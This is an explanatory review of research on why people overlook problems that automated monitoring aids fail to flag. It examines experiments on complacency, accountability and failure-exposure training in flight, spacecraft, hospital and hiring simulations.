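# Reducing omission errors in automated monitoring: accountability, training with failures, and returning tasks to people

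## What is an omission error, and why do people make it?

In automated monitoring, a machine checks a process for problems and alerts or advises a person when it detects one. Pilots and power-plant operators have worked with such systems for decades, and similar software screens medical images and bank payments before a human reviews them. A person usually stays in charge, on the assumption that he or she will catch whatever the machine misses. Psychologists have tested that assumption in experiments since the early 1990s, and it has held up badly. People tend to overlook problems that the machine does not flag, including some they would easily have noticed on their own.

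Researchers have tried three main remedies for omission errors: holding operators accountable for their monitoring, letting trainees experience machine failures, and returning the monitoring task to the person from time to time. Most of the founding experiments date from 1993 to 2012 and used simple scripted programs, not AI. Whether a remedy works depends on what causes the errors, and researchers are less sure of the cause than of the size of the effect.

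### The terms

An *omission error* is a person's failure to respond to a critical event because an automated aid did not flag it. The *aid* is the system that monitors for problems and alerts or advises the person. A spelling checker, for example, underlines any word missing from its dictionary, so it doesn't underline "form" where the writer meant "from". This is an *automation miss*, a critical event that the aid fails to flag. If the writer then sends the letter with the mistake in it because nothing was underlined, the writer has made an omission error.

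Suppose the checker underlines a client's surname and suggests a common noun, and the writer accepts the change even though the client's letter is open on the desk. The writer has made a *commission error*, which means following an aid's wrong advice although other available information contradicts it. Professionals make these errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, though the experimenters had reminded them of five other fire indicators. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

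*Reliance* means taking no action while an automated aid is silent, as when a writer leaves text alone because the spell checker hasn't put a red line under it. *Compliance* means acting when the aid gives an alert, as when the writer changes a word because a red line has appeared. Omission errors come from reliance and commission errors from compliance, so a remedy for one may not reduce the other. Learning to distrust the red lines, for example, does not teach a writer whether to trust the unmarked text.

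*Complacency* means checking an automated function less often than its reliability warrants. A single omission error does not prove complacency, because the term describes how someone checks rather than the outcome, and checking a very reliable aid only rarely can be sensible.

It is also hard to prove that a single oversight was an omission error. An oversight counts as one only if the aid's silence caused it, and people overlook things without an aid too. To show that the silence caused oversights, an experimenter has to present the same events to people with and without an aid and compare how many each group misses.

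### With an aid and without one

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and her co-authors Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick made that comparison in an experiment published in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the wider project, describes the method in detail.

Eighty students each sat alone at a computer for eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes each. In one quarter of the screen, the student constantly had to use a joystick to keep a drifting target circle lined up with a symbol for the aircraft. On a map below it, a small square moved past coloured triangles, and the student pressed a matching button at each one, as if radioing in a position. Another quarter of the screen showed gauges. When a gauge occasionally entered a red zone, the student had ten seconds to press its button, or a reset button if three went red together.

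Half the students also had an aid, which announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid could miss events or give wrong advice, but that the gauges and the map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid gave correct advice on 88, gave wrong advice on six and stayed silent on six. The six it missed were two of each kind of event (a triangle on the map, a single gauge, three gauges at once). The other half of the students met the same events without an aid, so both groups had the same information about the six events the aid missed. Any button press counted as noticing, even the wrong one, so a miss meant the student had done nothing.

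Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six on average. Students without it missed 0.18.

Over the whole session, though, the aided students did better, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. Skitka reports those totals, the scores on the 88 routine events, and the average errors. Subtraction gives the remaining entries here:

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
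| Aid gave correct advice (88) | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Aid silent (6) | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Aid gave wrong advice (6) | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All events (100) | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid led to about eleven more correct responses on the routine events and about six fewer on the twelve events where it failed. If those rates held, the advantage would have disappeared once the aid failed on roughly a fifth of all events. This calculation also treats every event as equally important, which is reasonable for coloured triangles but would not be for engine fires.

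In the NASA report's discussion of the results, Skitka says the aided students were 65% accurate on the silent events, but the correct figure is 59%. They missed 2.44 of the six events, or 41%, and the totals in the table add up only if they caught the other 3.56. Aviation Today, reporting on the published article, also gives a miss rate of 41% for the aided students, compared with 3% for the unaided students. It gives 65% as the rate at which students followed the aid's false prompts, which matches Skitka's own count of 3.92 commission errors out of six. Most likely, the report used the commission rate by mistake in a sentence about omissions.

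The aided students left the monitoring to the aid even though they underestimated it. Only three of the 40 remembered it as fully reliable, and on average the group put its reliability in announcing events at 81%, when the true figure was 94%. Blind faith in the aid is therefore a poor explanation for why they missed so much.

A questionnaire after the session gives better clues to why students made omission errors. Students made more of them if they agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map (a correlation of 0.44), or if they believed that it made their responses more accurate (also 0.44). The more often students thought the aid had given wrong advice, the fewer omission errors they made (−0.35). According to one sentence in Skitka's summary, students who believed the aid was reliable made the fewest errors, but the signs of the correlations leave little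 doubt that this is backwards. These correlations don't show what caused the errors. The analysis covered 39 students, who answered after the session, and a student who had just relied on the aid for an hour might have reported "off-loading" simply to describe what they had done.

In Skitka's next experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs with the same kind of aid. They made an average of 1.85 omission errors out of six, though about half made none. So the tendency is common but far from universal, and a group average can hide the fact that many people check quite well.

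### A steady aid and a second task

Every student in the 1999 experiment had to keep up a tracking task, and the aid performed equally well throughout. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) had already shown that both conditions matter a great deal.

Their 40 participants completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They did the tracking and fuel management by hand, while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine detected most malfunctions, and participants had to notice the ones it missed and step in. Reliability meant the percentage of malfunctions that the routine detected. For some participants, it stayed either high (87.5%) or low (56.25%) throughout. For others, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes.

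Participants detected 33% of the automation misses when reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes under automation control, so people became complacent during the session. When the researchers removed the tracking and fuel management tasks, leaving only monitoring, participants detected nearly all the automation misses, and varying the reliability no longer made a difference.

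People could see the malfunctions well when monitoring was their only task, which rules out the explanation that the malfunctions were simply hard to see.

The constant-reliability result is surprising because some participants in that condition had an aid that consistently missed more than four in ten malfunctions. They met more automation misses than the variable group, whose aid alternated between the two reliability levels and missed about 28% on average. If the 33% figure applies to them as well as to the participants with the better aid, changes in reliability, rather than the number of failures, seem to keep people checking. A plausible explanation is that people settle on a rate of checking once the aid's behaviour looks stable, and keep revising it while that behaviour continues to surprise them. Deliberately making an aid worse every ten minutes would be of little use in service,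 but the finding is directly relevant to how a trainer might schedule failures.

All these failure rates are far higher than would be acceptable in a commercial product. A real aid may work for months between misses. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) came closer to that situation by having the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. Participants who also had other flight tasks were less likely to notice the failure than those who only monitored the same display, and they did worse when it came in the last ten minutes than in the first ten. Each person contributed only one detection or miss, so the estimates are rough. Each failure was also the participant's first, and people handle first failures worse than later ones. Still, the pattern matches the 1993 results in that people monitor less well when they have other tasks, and their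 monitoring gets worse over time.

### Where attention goes

Most researchers explain these results by attention. People who have to divide limited attention among several tasks tend to favor those where neglect shows immediately. A tracking target drifts as soon as the person stops correcting it, whereas a gauge monitored by an automated aid can go unchecked for minutes, nearly always without consequence. Each uneventful period makes checking seem less necessary, so people check less often, and eventually the automation misses a problem when they aren't looking.

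The account fits the delay of about 20 minutes and the single-task result, since a person with one task has nothing else to attend to. It fits one of Skitka's findings less well. If the aid freed attention from the gauges, some of it should have gone to tracking, but students tracked no better with the aid than without it. Nor did the aided students rate the session as easier or report putting in less effort. The tracking score may have been too coarse to show a small gain, or people with an aid may simply do less, without putting the freed attention to use. Skitka and her co-authors leaned towards the second view, and Aviation Today quotes them: "Most people will take the road of least cognitive effort." They compared the aid to a colleague. People tend to work less hard when they share a task with a group, an effect psychologists call social loafing, and the aid may count as a member of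 the group.

Metzger and Parasuraman, in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), tested experienced, fully qualified air traffic controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, in which pilots choose more of their own routes and share responsibility with controllers for keeping aircraft apart. An aid that warned of coming conflicts between aircraft improved the controllers' performance while it worked. When it failed to flag a particular conflict, they were worse at detecting that conflict than when they had no aid, the same pattern Skitka found in students. Metzger and Parasuraman also recorded eye movements, which show more directly where attention goes. Missed conflicts were associated with fewer looks at the radar display, where the conflict was visible throughout.

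People can miss automation failures even when the gauges are in front of them, which counts against the simplest version of the attention account, that they only need to be made to look. In the early experiments, the automated task was at the edge of the screen and the manual tasks were in the middle, so the gauges may have been out of the way. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, moved the automated task to the centre, but monitoring under constant reliability remained poor. Duley, Westerman and colleagues (1997), in *Effects of Display Superimposition on Monitoring of Automation*, laid the monitoring display over the tracking display, so that anyone following the target had the gauges in the same line of sight, and people still overlooked automation misses.

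So people can look at something without paying attention to it. A driver on a familiar road can look straight at a new sign and not take it in, and something similar probably happens when an operator looks at a gauge they consider someone else's responsibility. The controllers' eye movements show that sparse looking is associated with missing things, but not that more looking would have prevented the misses. The two display experiments suggest that more looking might not be enough by itself. A rule that requires operators to glance at a panel every minute, or a camera that confirms they have done so, could make them look without making them pay attention.

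### What an intervention could change

To reduce omission errors, an intervention has to change what people do when the aid gives no alert. These experiments suggest three ways it might do so.

The most direct of these is the motive to check. Checking takes effort and nearly always turns up nothing, so someone who feels that the aid has taken over responsibility has little reason to do it. Accountability is meant to supply a reason, because operators who expect to justify their monitoring to somebody else can no longer treat it as the aid's responsibility. Skitka found a correlation between off-loaded responsibility and omission errors, as one would expect if motive mattered, but this evidence is too weak to settle the question alone. Motivated operators might also look more often without noticing more, since the superimposed display example shows how little looking can help.

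People who are eager to do well may still see no point in searching for a failure that seems unlikely, so expectation matters separately from motive. The evidence on expectation is mixed. The 1993 participants with a changeable aid caught 82% of its misses, so their expectations of the aid, or their uncertainty about it, kept them watching. Yet Skitka's aided students missed 41% of the silent events, even though they had been told in advance that the aid was fallible and underestimated its reliability. The beliefs people report on a questionnaire do not seem to control what they pay attention to from minute to minute. The pilots who shut down an engine on the basis of one message, even though their written answers showed they knew better, are another example. Failure exposure is training in which the aid is deliberately made to fail, in the hope that trainees who have been caught out by a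 failure will monitor more closely than those who have only been warned.

The remaining approach is to have people practice again with the raw signals, meaning the gauges, maps and radar returns that the aid itself depends on. People who leave the monitoring to the aid may lose the habit of scanning these signals. Adaptive task allocation, which moves a task between automation and person during operation, can give the monitoring back for a while. This may protect against a loss of skill over years of work, but lost skill can hardly have been the problem in these experiments. Participants who had only the gauges to watch read them almost perfectly, and the others' performance declined within about 20 minutes, too soon for anyone to forget how to read a gauge. If a period of manual monitoring improves performance on that timescale, it more likely restores the habit of scanning than the ability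 to scan, and that habit may well fade again.

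## Do people miss less when they must answer for their monitoring?

Accountability is the expectation of having to justify oneself to someone else. People often use the word interchangeably with responsibility, but *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) treats responsibility as an obligation and accountability as being prepared to explain one's actions and omissions to others. A night guard whose contract assigns him a row of security screens is responsible for them, and he becomes accountable when he expects his supervisor to ask in the morning what he watched and why.

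Requiring people to check an automated aid has done little by itself to prevent errors. In her experiment with 144 students, Skitka told some that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and told others that they must. Those who had to check made an average of 3.31 commission errors out of six, against 3.84 for those who could choose, but the difference was not statistically significant. The requirement made no significant difference to omission errors either. This is less surprising, because the students were told to check what the aid announced, and an omission error means missing an event that the aid did not announce.

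Working with a partner did not help much either. Skitka found no significant difference in omission errors between pairs of students and students who worked alone. In half of the sessions, two students worked as pilot and co-pilot, and she told both that they were responsible for monitoring. She also gave the co-pilot 75 two-digit multiplication problems to stand in for a real co-pilot's other duties. These problems may have taken up much of the co-pilot's attention, but social loafing could also explain the result, since neither student expected to have to explain themselves to the other afterwards.

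### How experimenters make people accountable

Wilkins set up accountability with just one line in a set of training slides, telling half of his participants that an expert would interview them at the end and ask them to justify their strategies. He told the other half that a hard-drive fault had stopped the computer from collecting data, and he left an unplugged external drive next to the computer to make the story believable.

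That kind of control group makes the results harder to interpret. People who think the computer is recording nothing have less reason to try than they would in most workplaces. If the accountable group does better, its members may have worked harder than usual, or the control group may have worked less hard than usual, and an employer would benefit from accountability only in the first case.

The effect of accountability also depends on the audience and the timing. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on social judgments and choices and concluded that accountability can weaken a bias, leave it unchanged or make it stronger. People think harder and more self-critically mainly when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is reasonably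 well informed, has a legitimate reason for asking, and cares about accuracy and how people reached their judgments. Few arrangements at work meet all of these conditions. In an interview carried by Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, had earlier tested an explanation for why the audience matters so much. People who know what their audience believes can avoid the effort of careful thought by agreeing with it. If they don't know, and have not yet taken a position, they have to anticipate objections, which makes them more critical of their own reasoning. People who have already committed themselves tend to focus on defending what they said or did.

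These findings come from studies of opinions and choices, so they don't transfer directly to monitoring. An operator makes an omission error by carrying on with something else while a gauge moves into the red, so there is no moment of decision before which to announce accountability. The nearest equivalent is probably the start of a shift, before the operator has begun leaving the gauges to the aid. An operator who learns halfway through that someone will want an account of the last two hours already has their earlier monitoring to defend.

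Participants in a monitoring study can easily guess that the experimenters want accurate monitoring. At work, the people an operator answers to may want something else. *Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment in which account, research and creative staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. When held accountable, they sometimes stressed whatever the people they answered to would find acceptable rather than the most accurate information. Similarly, an operator whose supervisor complains mostly about delays could respond to accountability by checking less.

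### Answering for results or for method

*Outcome accountability* means expecting to justify one's results to others. *Process accountability* means expecting to justify how one monitored and decided, whatever the result. For example, a bank clerk might review payments after software has screened them for fraud. Under outcome accountability, her manager asks how many fraudulent payments she missed this year. Under process accountability, the manager asks how she chose which unflagged payments to open, even if there was no fraud.

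Psychologists who study judgment have mostly preferred process accountability. They worry that people who expect to be judged on their results become anxious, think less flexibly, and persist with a failing decision in the hope of rescuing it. The evidence is more mixed than this preference suggests, and some researchers have defended outcome accountability.

A more practical difficulty with monitoring is that results show very little about how well a person checks. Suppose the software misses one fraud in every 2,000 payments it leaves unflagged, and the clerk handles 24,000 of these payments a year. About 12 of them will be frauds. If she opens 5% of the payments at random and recognises every fraud she opens, she will catch 0.6 frauds a year on average and miss 11.4. A colleague who opens none will miss all 12. Their manager could not tell them apart by their results, but a log would show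 that one clerk opened 1,200 payments and the other opened none.

A log can also be misleading, because people can open a payment without reading it, much as participants in the superimposed-display experiment overlooked failures in their direct line of sight. To measure more than clicks, process accountability has to include some questions about what the person noticed.

Results are more informative in a laboratory. Skitka's aid missed six events in about an hour, so a careless student could expect an embarrassing score. Outcome accountability might therefore work well there but much less well in a job where the aid misses one event a year.

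### The student experiment

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability as a remedy in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), giving students the same simulated flight task used to compare aided and unaided monitoring. Some students expected to answer for their overall performance and some for the accuracy of their decisions, while a control group was not accountable.

Both forms of accountability lowered error rates. According to Wilkins's summary of the experiment, the improvement included both omission and commission errors. The experiment is the most direct evidence that accountability can reduce omissions, because the experimenters decided which students were accountable. Differences in conscientiousness between students could explain Skitka's earlier correlation between off-loaded responsibility and omission errors, but they are much less likely to explain this result.

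The result also fits Skitka and her co-authors' conclusions about what caused the errors. They attributed omission errors to lapses in vigilance, and commission errors partly to failing to take other information into account and partly to a belief that the aid's judgment was better. A stronger motive to check should help with the lapses, but it would do less for someone who reads the gauge correctly and still believes the aid.

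Accountability for decision accuracy and accountability for overall performance are both closer to outcome accountability than to process accountability. Although decision accuracy concerns decisions, it is a result, and overall performance is even more clearly one. A student who never looked at the gauges but pressed the right button by luck would still have been accurate. Describing either condition as process accountability therefore goes beyond what the experiment tested.

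Accountability for accuracy and accountability for process may have overlapped in practice, because a student who expects to discuss her accuracy with an experimenter may well prepare to explain how she worked. The paper also defines accountability by its intended effect on thinking, as "pressure to attend to more information" and to combine it in more complicated ways, which is a change in process whatever the student has to answer for. But neither condition asked students to justify their method regardless of their score, so the experiment can't show how process accountability would have compared.

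The simulation study gives some reason to doubt that holding people accountable for outcomes harms their monitoring. The harms that worry psychologists arise mostly in tasks where people weigh ambiguous evidence or have an earlier decision to protect. In this simulation, a gauge was either in the red zone or not, and looking at it more often could only help. In a task that simple, people who want good results and people who want to defend their method both have reason to check the gauges often.

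What people must answer for probably matters as well. Both conditions covered responses to the gauges and the map. If an experimenter had promised to discuss only the joystick task, students would have had a good reason to watch the gauges even less. Something similar could happen at work, where managers tend to ask about whatever is easiest to measure. A reviewer who answers only for the number of cases she closes per day has no added reason to look at the cases the aid passed over.

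Another limit of the earlier research, Wilkins points out, is that the experimenter acted as an authority figure and stayed nearby. Most operators don't work with an examiner close by. People are more obedient when an authority is present, so the experimenter's presence could account for part of the gain.

The averages may also not show who benefited. If about half the students made no omission errors, as in Skitka's sample of 144, the improvement must have come mainly from the other half. Many of those students could have made slightly fewer errors, or a few could have changed completely. An employer would want to know which, because one operator who never checks may be more dangerous than several who sometimes forget.

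### Airline pilots

Professional pilots are more like the people an employer would want to influence than are students taking part for course credit, who have little at stake. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of glass-cockpit aircraft, which have computer screens in place of most dials, fly simulated flights with opportunities for both omission and commission errors. The researchers varied whether the pilots were accountable, but this had no significant effect on performance.

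The researchers also used the data to compare pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation with pilots who did not. Those who felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation against other instruments, and they made fewer errors.

The researchers' earlier publications emphasized this second finding. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) described parallel experiments with students and pilots, and attributed the improvement to people who perceived themselves as accountable. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) used almost the same description. These people were not necessarily the ones the experimenters had made accountable. Some pilots in the control group may have felt accountable anyway, and some in the accountable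 group may have disregarded the instruction. A reader of either summary could therefore easily be misled into thinking that making people accountable had worked for both students and pilots.

When researchers group pilots by how accountable they felt, instead of by the conditions they were assigned, it is harder to tell whether feeling accountable improved their monitoring. A conscientious pilot is likely both to feel accountable and to check the instruments, even if neither causes the other. Experience or recent training could produce both too. Causation could also run the other way, since a pilot who has just checked everything carefully has good reason to describe himself as accountable. A comparison that researchers choose after seeing the main result deserves extra caution, because if they divide the pilots in enough ways, at least one division will probably show a difference by chance.

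Feeling accountable may still help pilots, but the correlation doesn't show whether an airline could get other pilots to check more by making them feel accountable.

Professional pilots may already feel accountable because their licences and their passengers' lives are at stake, so the promise of an interview may add little. If so, both groups of pilots would have felt highly accountable, and the null result would be only weak evidence that accountability doesn't reduce omissions.

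The pilots who did not report feeling accountable are evidence against the reply. If nearly every pilot had arrived with a strong sense of accountability, Mosier and colleagues could not have usefully compared those who felt it with those who did not. Professional accountability also does not seem to offer much protection against error. Nearly all the pilots who saw the false engine-fire message still shut down an engine. That was a commission error, so it is not conclusive evidence about omissions, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that professionals are already as careful as accountability could make them.

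The reply is more convincing if it is narrowed to what pilots feel accountable for. A pilot may feel fully accountable for landing safely but not at all for how often she checks the automation against the instruments. A general reminder of her duty would then change little. This distinction fits the finding that the more careful pilots felt accountable for how they worked with the automation as well as for their performance. It also suggests that an airline should ask pilots specific questions, such as how they confirmed that the aircraft had captured the selected altitude.

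The simulator may also have weakened the manipulation. Pilots who fly for researchers know their flying is being studied, so those in the control group may have felt watched whatever they were told. Students at a university computer could more easily believe that nobody cared how they did. If this explanation is right, the pilots' profession was not the problem, and the experiment failed to make the two groups feel different.

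Sample size is another possible reason. Airline pilots are hard to recruit, and studies of them tend to be small, so a moderate benefit could fail to reach significance. A nonsignificant result leaves the size of the effect uncertain and doesn't show that it is zero.

An experiment could separate these explanations by measuring how accountable each pilot feels after the announcement but before the flight. If the announcement did not change how accountable the pilots felt, the manipulation failed. If they felt more accountable and still overlooked the same failures, accountability itself would be a weak remedy. Either way, the researchers would have to compare the groups as originally assigned. Until someone does this, the evidence that accountability reduces omission errors comes from students, and the one direct test on pilots gives no good reason to expect the same from professionals.

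### Later experiments

Researchers have since tested accountability with other kinds of automation, including AI, but they have mostly measured outcomes other than omission errors. Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 undergraduates identify targets in a simulated combat task, using an automated aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students made more identification errors with the 60% aid, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

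An operator in combat can shoot at an ally or fail to recognise an enemy. The second mistake could be an omission error if the aid gave no warning, but the reported result does not separate omissions from other identification errors. Shah and Bliss were mainly concerned with people complying too readily with faulty advice, so their result is better evidence about commission errors.

Even for those, the experiment leaves some doubt. The gap between the two aids could have closed because accountable students did better with the poor aid or because they did worse with the good one. The first is more likely, but the closed gap doesn't prove it. If each student worked under only one of the four combinations of reliability and accountability, there were about 13 students in each, too few for a precise estimate. Even the better aid was wrong in one case out of five, so the experiment provides little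 evidence of how accountability affects people whose aid is almost always right, which is when omission errors are hardest to prevent.

Wilkins tested whether accountability would work without an authority figure in the room. He presented himself as an assistant who knew little about the research, and gave the accountability instruction on slides. Each participant ran a simulated hospital for 16 minutes, treating patients by assigning doctors, nurses and surgeons to rooms. A computer agent ran a second hospital, which was busy at different times. The participant could lend staff to the agent, which lent a similar amount in return. One recording failed, leaving 20 people in each group.

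| Average per participant | Expected an interview | Told that no data were being collected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff lent to the agent | 13.9 | 9.25 |
| Patients the agent treated | 57.95 | 53.2 |
| Patients the participant treated | 79.6 | 82.6 |
| Patients treated in total | 137.55 | 135.8 |

The first three differences are statistically significant, and the last is not. Participants who expected an interview lent more staff, which helped the agent but meant losing some of their own patients. Wilkins takes the lending as a sign of greater engagement with the system as a whole. Participants may also have wanted to look good, since someone who expects to explain her strategy may prefer one that sounds generous. Accountability changed how people behaved but did not clearly improve the two hospitals' combined results.

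The experiment supports the idea that a written instruction can influence people even when no authority is present. But Wilkins did not measure missed events, and his participants shared work with the automation rather than watching for its failures. He also tried to measure how accountable participants felt, but the measure failed. When asked how prepared they were to justify their decisions, the accountable participants rated themselves slightly lower than the others (5.55 against 5.95 on a seven-point scale), a difference that could easily be chance. Wilkins suggests that people who thought no record existed may have felt confident because nothing could contradict their story. If he is right, the question measured confidence rather than accountability, and the strength of the manipulation remains unknown.

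León, Chiou and Wilkins, in *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, describe an experiment with the same number of participants as the one in the thesis, a similar task, and the same split between people who did and did not expect to justify their strategy. It is almost certainly the same experiment, so it should not count as a replication. They call the computer agent an AI agent, but in the thesis the agent follows a simple tit-for-tat rule, so the experiment adds little about AI in particular.

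A study of hiring is closer to current uses of AI, though it tested responsibility rather than accountability. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer and Prassl (2023) asked people to preselect job applicants using an AI system's recommendations. Some participants received only general information about the system. Others also learned that it could make errors, or that they were responsible for the decision. The researchers recorded how thoroughly people checked the information behind the recommendations and how suitable their chosen applicants were.

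People who checked more thoroughly chose more suitable applicants. Telling people about system errors led them to check more, but telling them about their responsibility did not, which surprised the researchers. This is not a fair test of accountability, because a person can accept that a decision is hers without expecting anybody to question her about it. Still, the result agrees with Skitka's finding that students who had to verify the aid's instructions did little better than students who could choose whether to verify them.

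Kupfer and Prassl measured how people treated recommendations they were shown, and participants had a file to open for every applicant. In an omission error in hiring, however, the software would reject a suitable applicant before anyone saw the file. To catch the error, the recruiter would have to search for someone whose name never appeared. Participants who check a recommendation more carefully after a warning about errors might still not make that search.

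## Does experiencing automation failures in training work better than being warned of them?

A trainer can warn a class in five minutes that the aid sometimes misses problems. Training with failures takes longer, because somebody has to build them into a simulator, wait for trainees to run into them, and then explain what went wrong. The extra work is only worthwhile if quicker methods don't work.

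### Lessons, reminders and practice

Skitka's experiment tested several simpler methods with 144 students. The students worked in 96 crews, half of them pairs and half a single student. Neither having a partner nor being told to verify the aid's announcements made a significant difference to omission errors. For half the crews, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with each of the aid's instructions. A third of the crews had a lesson on automation bias, the researchers' name for the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated aid, which leads to both omission and commission errors. The experimenters explained both kinds of error and how to avoid them, including by watching the gauges and the map when the aid had announced nothing.

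Neither the reminder nor the lesson reduced omission errors. The lesson reduced commission errors to an average of 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 for students who had been told only that they could check the aid. So the students had learned from the lesson, but they applied it only to what the aid announced.

The reminder was unlikely to prevent omissions because it appeared only when the aid gave an instruction, and the aid gave none when it missed an event. A student who followed every reminder would have checked all of the aid's instructions but still had no prompt to look at the gauges in between.

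It is more surprising that the lesson failed, because it did tell students to look when the aid was silent. It probably failed because nothing reminds students of it during a miss. Each instruction from the aid can prompt them to apply the lesson, but to catch a miss they have to keep it in mind for the whole session while they steer with a joystick. Someone who has resolved to be careful with suspicious emails is reminded by every email that arrives, but nothing prompts her to notice that an expected email never came. Kupfer and Prassl's participants, who checked job applicants more thoroughly after hearing that the software made errors, also had its recommendations in front of them as reminders.

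The lesson may have reduced omission errors a little. Each of the three instruction groups had 32 crews, and their scores varied a lot, so two groups would have had to differ by roughly 0.9 omission errors for the result to be significant. The overall average was only 1.85, and a drop of half an error could easily have been missed. But the same number of crews was enough to detect a drop of 1.25 in commission errors, so any benefit for omissions was probably smaller than that.

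Up to 60 minutes of practice did not make people less complacent either. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review of the research, concludes that simple practice cannot overcome complacency. Practice mainly improves a person's ability to do the task, and people in the early experiments did not lack that ability.

Variable-priority training is more promising than another hour of ordinary practice because it gives trainees practice in dividing their attention, which most researchers think is the source of the problem. Trainees work on several tasks together while the trainer shifts the emphasis, prioritising tracking for a few minutes and then monitoring. The training has produced a trend towards better detection of automation misses, but the difference could still be due to chance, so the evidence is too weak to build a course on.

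### Two planted misses

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) directly compared warning people about automation failures with exposing them to failures in training. They recruited 24 engineering students who had never used their simulation, and excluded one who did not follow the procedure for detecting faults.

The students looked after the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. Five automatic subsystems kept cabin conditions such as oxygen, temperature and pressure within target ranges until a part such as a valve or sensor broke. An aid then normally raised an alarm, named the fault and listed the steps for handling it. The student acknowledged the alarm, controlled the damaged subsystem by hand and ordered a repair, which took a minute and worked only if the diagnosis was right. If the aid raised no alarm, the student had to detect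 the fault from tank levels, gas flows and a graph of the last four minutes.

Two side tasks competed for attention, as tracking had in the flight simulations. Students had to record a reading every minute and click on a symbol that appeared about once a minute. The displays they needed for monitoring stayed hidden until they clicked on them, then disappeared after ten seconds. The researchers could therefore count how often students checked the system, a more direct measure of complacency than whether they caught a fault.

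On the first day, everyone practised finding and managing faults without the aid in a four-hour session. On the second day, they trained with the aid in three 20-minute units, with ten faults in all. Every student was told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. The aid then handled all ten faults correctly for about half of the students, the warned group, but raised no alarm for two of the ten for the others, the exposed group. The exposed students recorded the faults they noticed, and the experimenter told them after each unit how well they had done, so anyone who overlooked one of the aid's misses in training would learn of it.

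The test came later in the same session, lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two correctly, missed the thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last. Students made an omission error if they did not switch the system into alarm mode before the cabin reached an extremely critical state.

| | Warned group | Exposed group |
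| --- | --- | --- |
| Displays opened per minute while the aid was silent | 14.43 | 19.06 |
| Omission errors at the first miss | 80% (8 of 10) | 18.2% (2 of 11) |
| Omission errors at the second miss | 22.2% (2 of 9) | 18.2% (2 of 11) |

Bahner and colleagues give only percentages, so the counts in the table are reconstructed from them. In groups of about a dozen, 18.2% must be two out of 11, and 22.2% two out of nine. The 80% could be four out of five or eight out of ten, but only eight out of ten would produce the significance level they report. These counts leave two of the 23 students out of the first comparison and three out of the second, which the paper doesn't explain. If one more of the nine warned students had made an error at the second miss, their error rate would have risen from 22% to 33%.

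The difference at the first miss is unlikely to be due to chance, even with groups this small, but the size of the benefit is much less certain. A 95% confidence interval based on the reconstructed counts runs from about 20 to 80 percentage points, so failure exposure might prevent most omission errors at a first miss or only a modest share of them.

Even the warned students checked the system often, opening a display about every four seconds in the periods before the first nine faults, when the aid was working properly. Yet eight out of ten of them failed to respond to the tenth fault in time. The students who caught that fault did not differ significantly in their earlier checking from those who didn't, though a real difference could easily go undetected with so few students. Exposure may also have changed which displays students opened, or how attentively they read them, as well as how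 many they opened.

### What the first miss taught

The exposed group's advantage disappeared at the second miss because the warned group had improved. Its error rate fell from 80% to 22% within three faults, while the exposed group's stayed the same. The warned students most likely learned from the first miss in the test what the others had already learned in training. People tend to do worse at the first automation failure they meet than at later ones, a pattern known as the *first-failure effect*. Training with failures lets people meet their first one where it does no harm.

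Even if one real miss teaches the same lesson, simulator training may still be worth paying for. In some jobs, the first real miss could kill somebody, and in others, people may never find out that they missed something. An unattended fault in the life-support simulation got worse until the cabin was in a critical state, which would have been hard to overlook. But in Skitka's flight task, a gauge that a student ignored returned to a safe reading by itself after ten seconds, so a student could miss one silent event after another and finish the session believing that she had monitored well. Similarly, a bank clerk who leaves a fraudulent payment unopened may not hear about it for months, if at all.

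Learning that the automation has failed may be the most important part of experiencing a failure in training. In the 1993 flight simulation, participants with a consistently unreliable aid seem to have monitored no better than those with a much more reliable one. If working with a faulty aid were enough, they should have been unusually watchful. The students exposed to failures in the 2008 study encountered only two misses in training, but the experimenter made sure they knew about both.

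This feedback also makes the experiment harder to interpret. Bahner and colleagues mention the fault records and the experimenter's comments only when they describe the exposed group. If the warned group had neither, the exposed students had both experienced misses and had an experimenter go over their fault detection with them three times. Some of their advantage could then have come from accountability. Isolating the effect of the misses would require giving both groups the same records and feedback.

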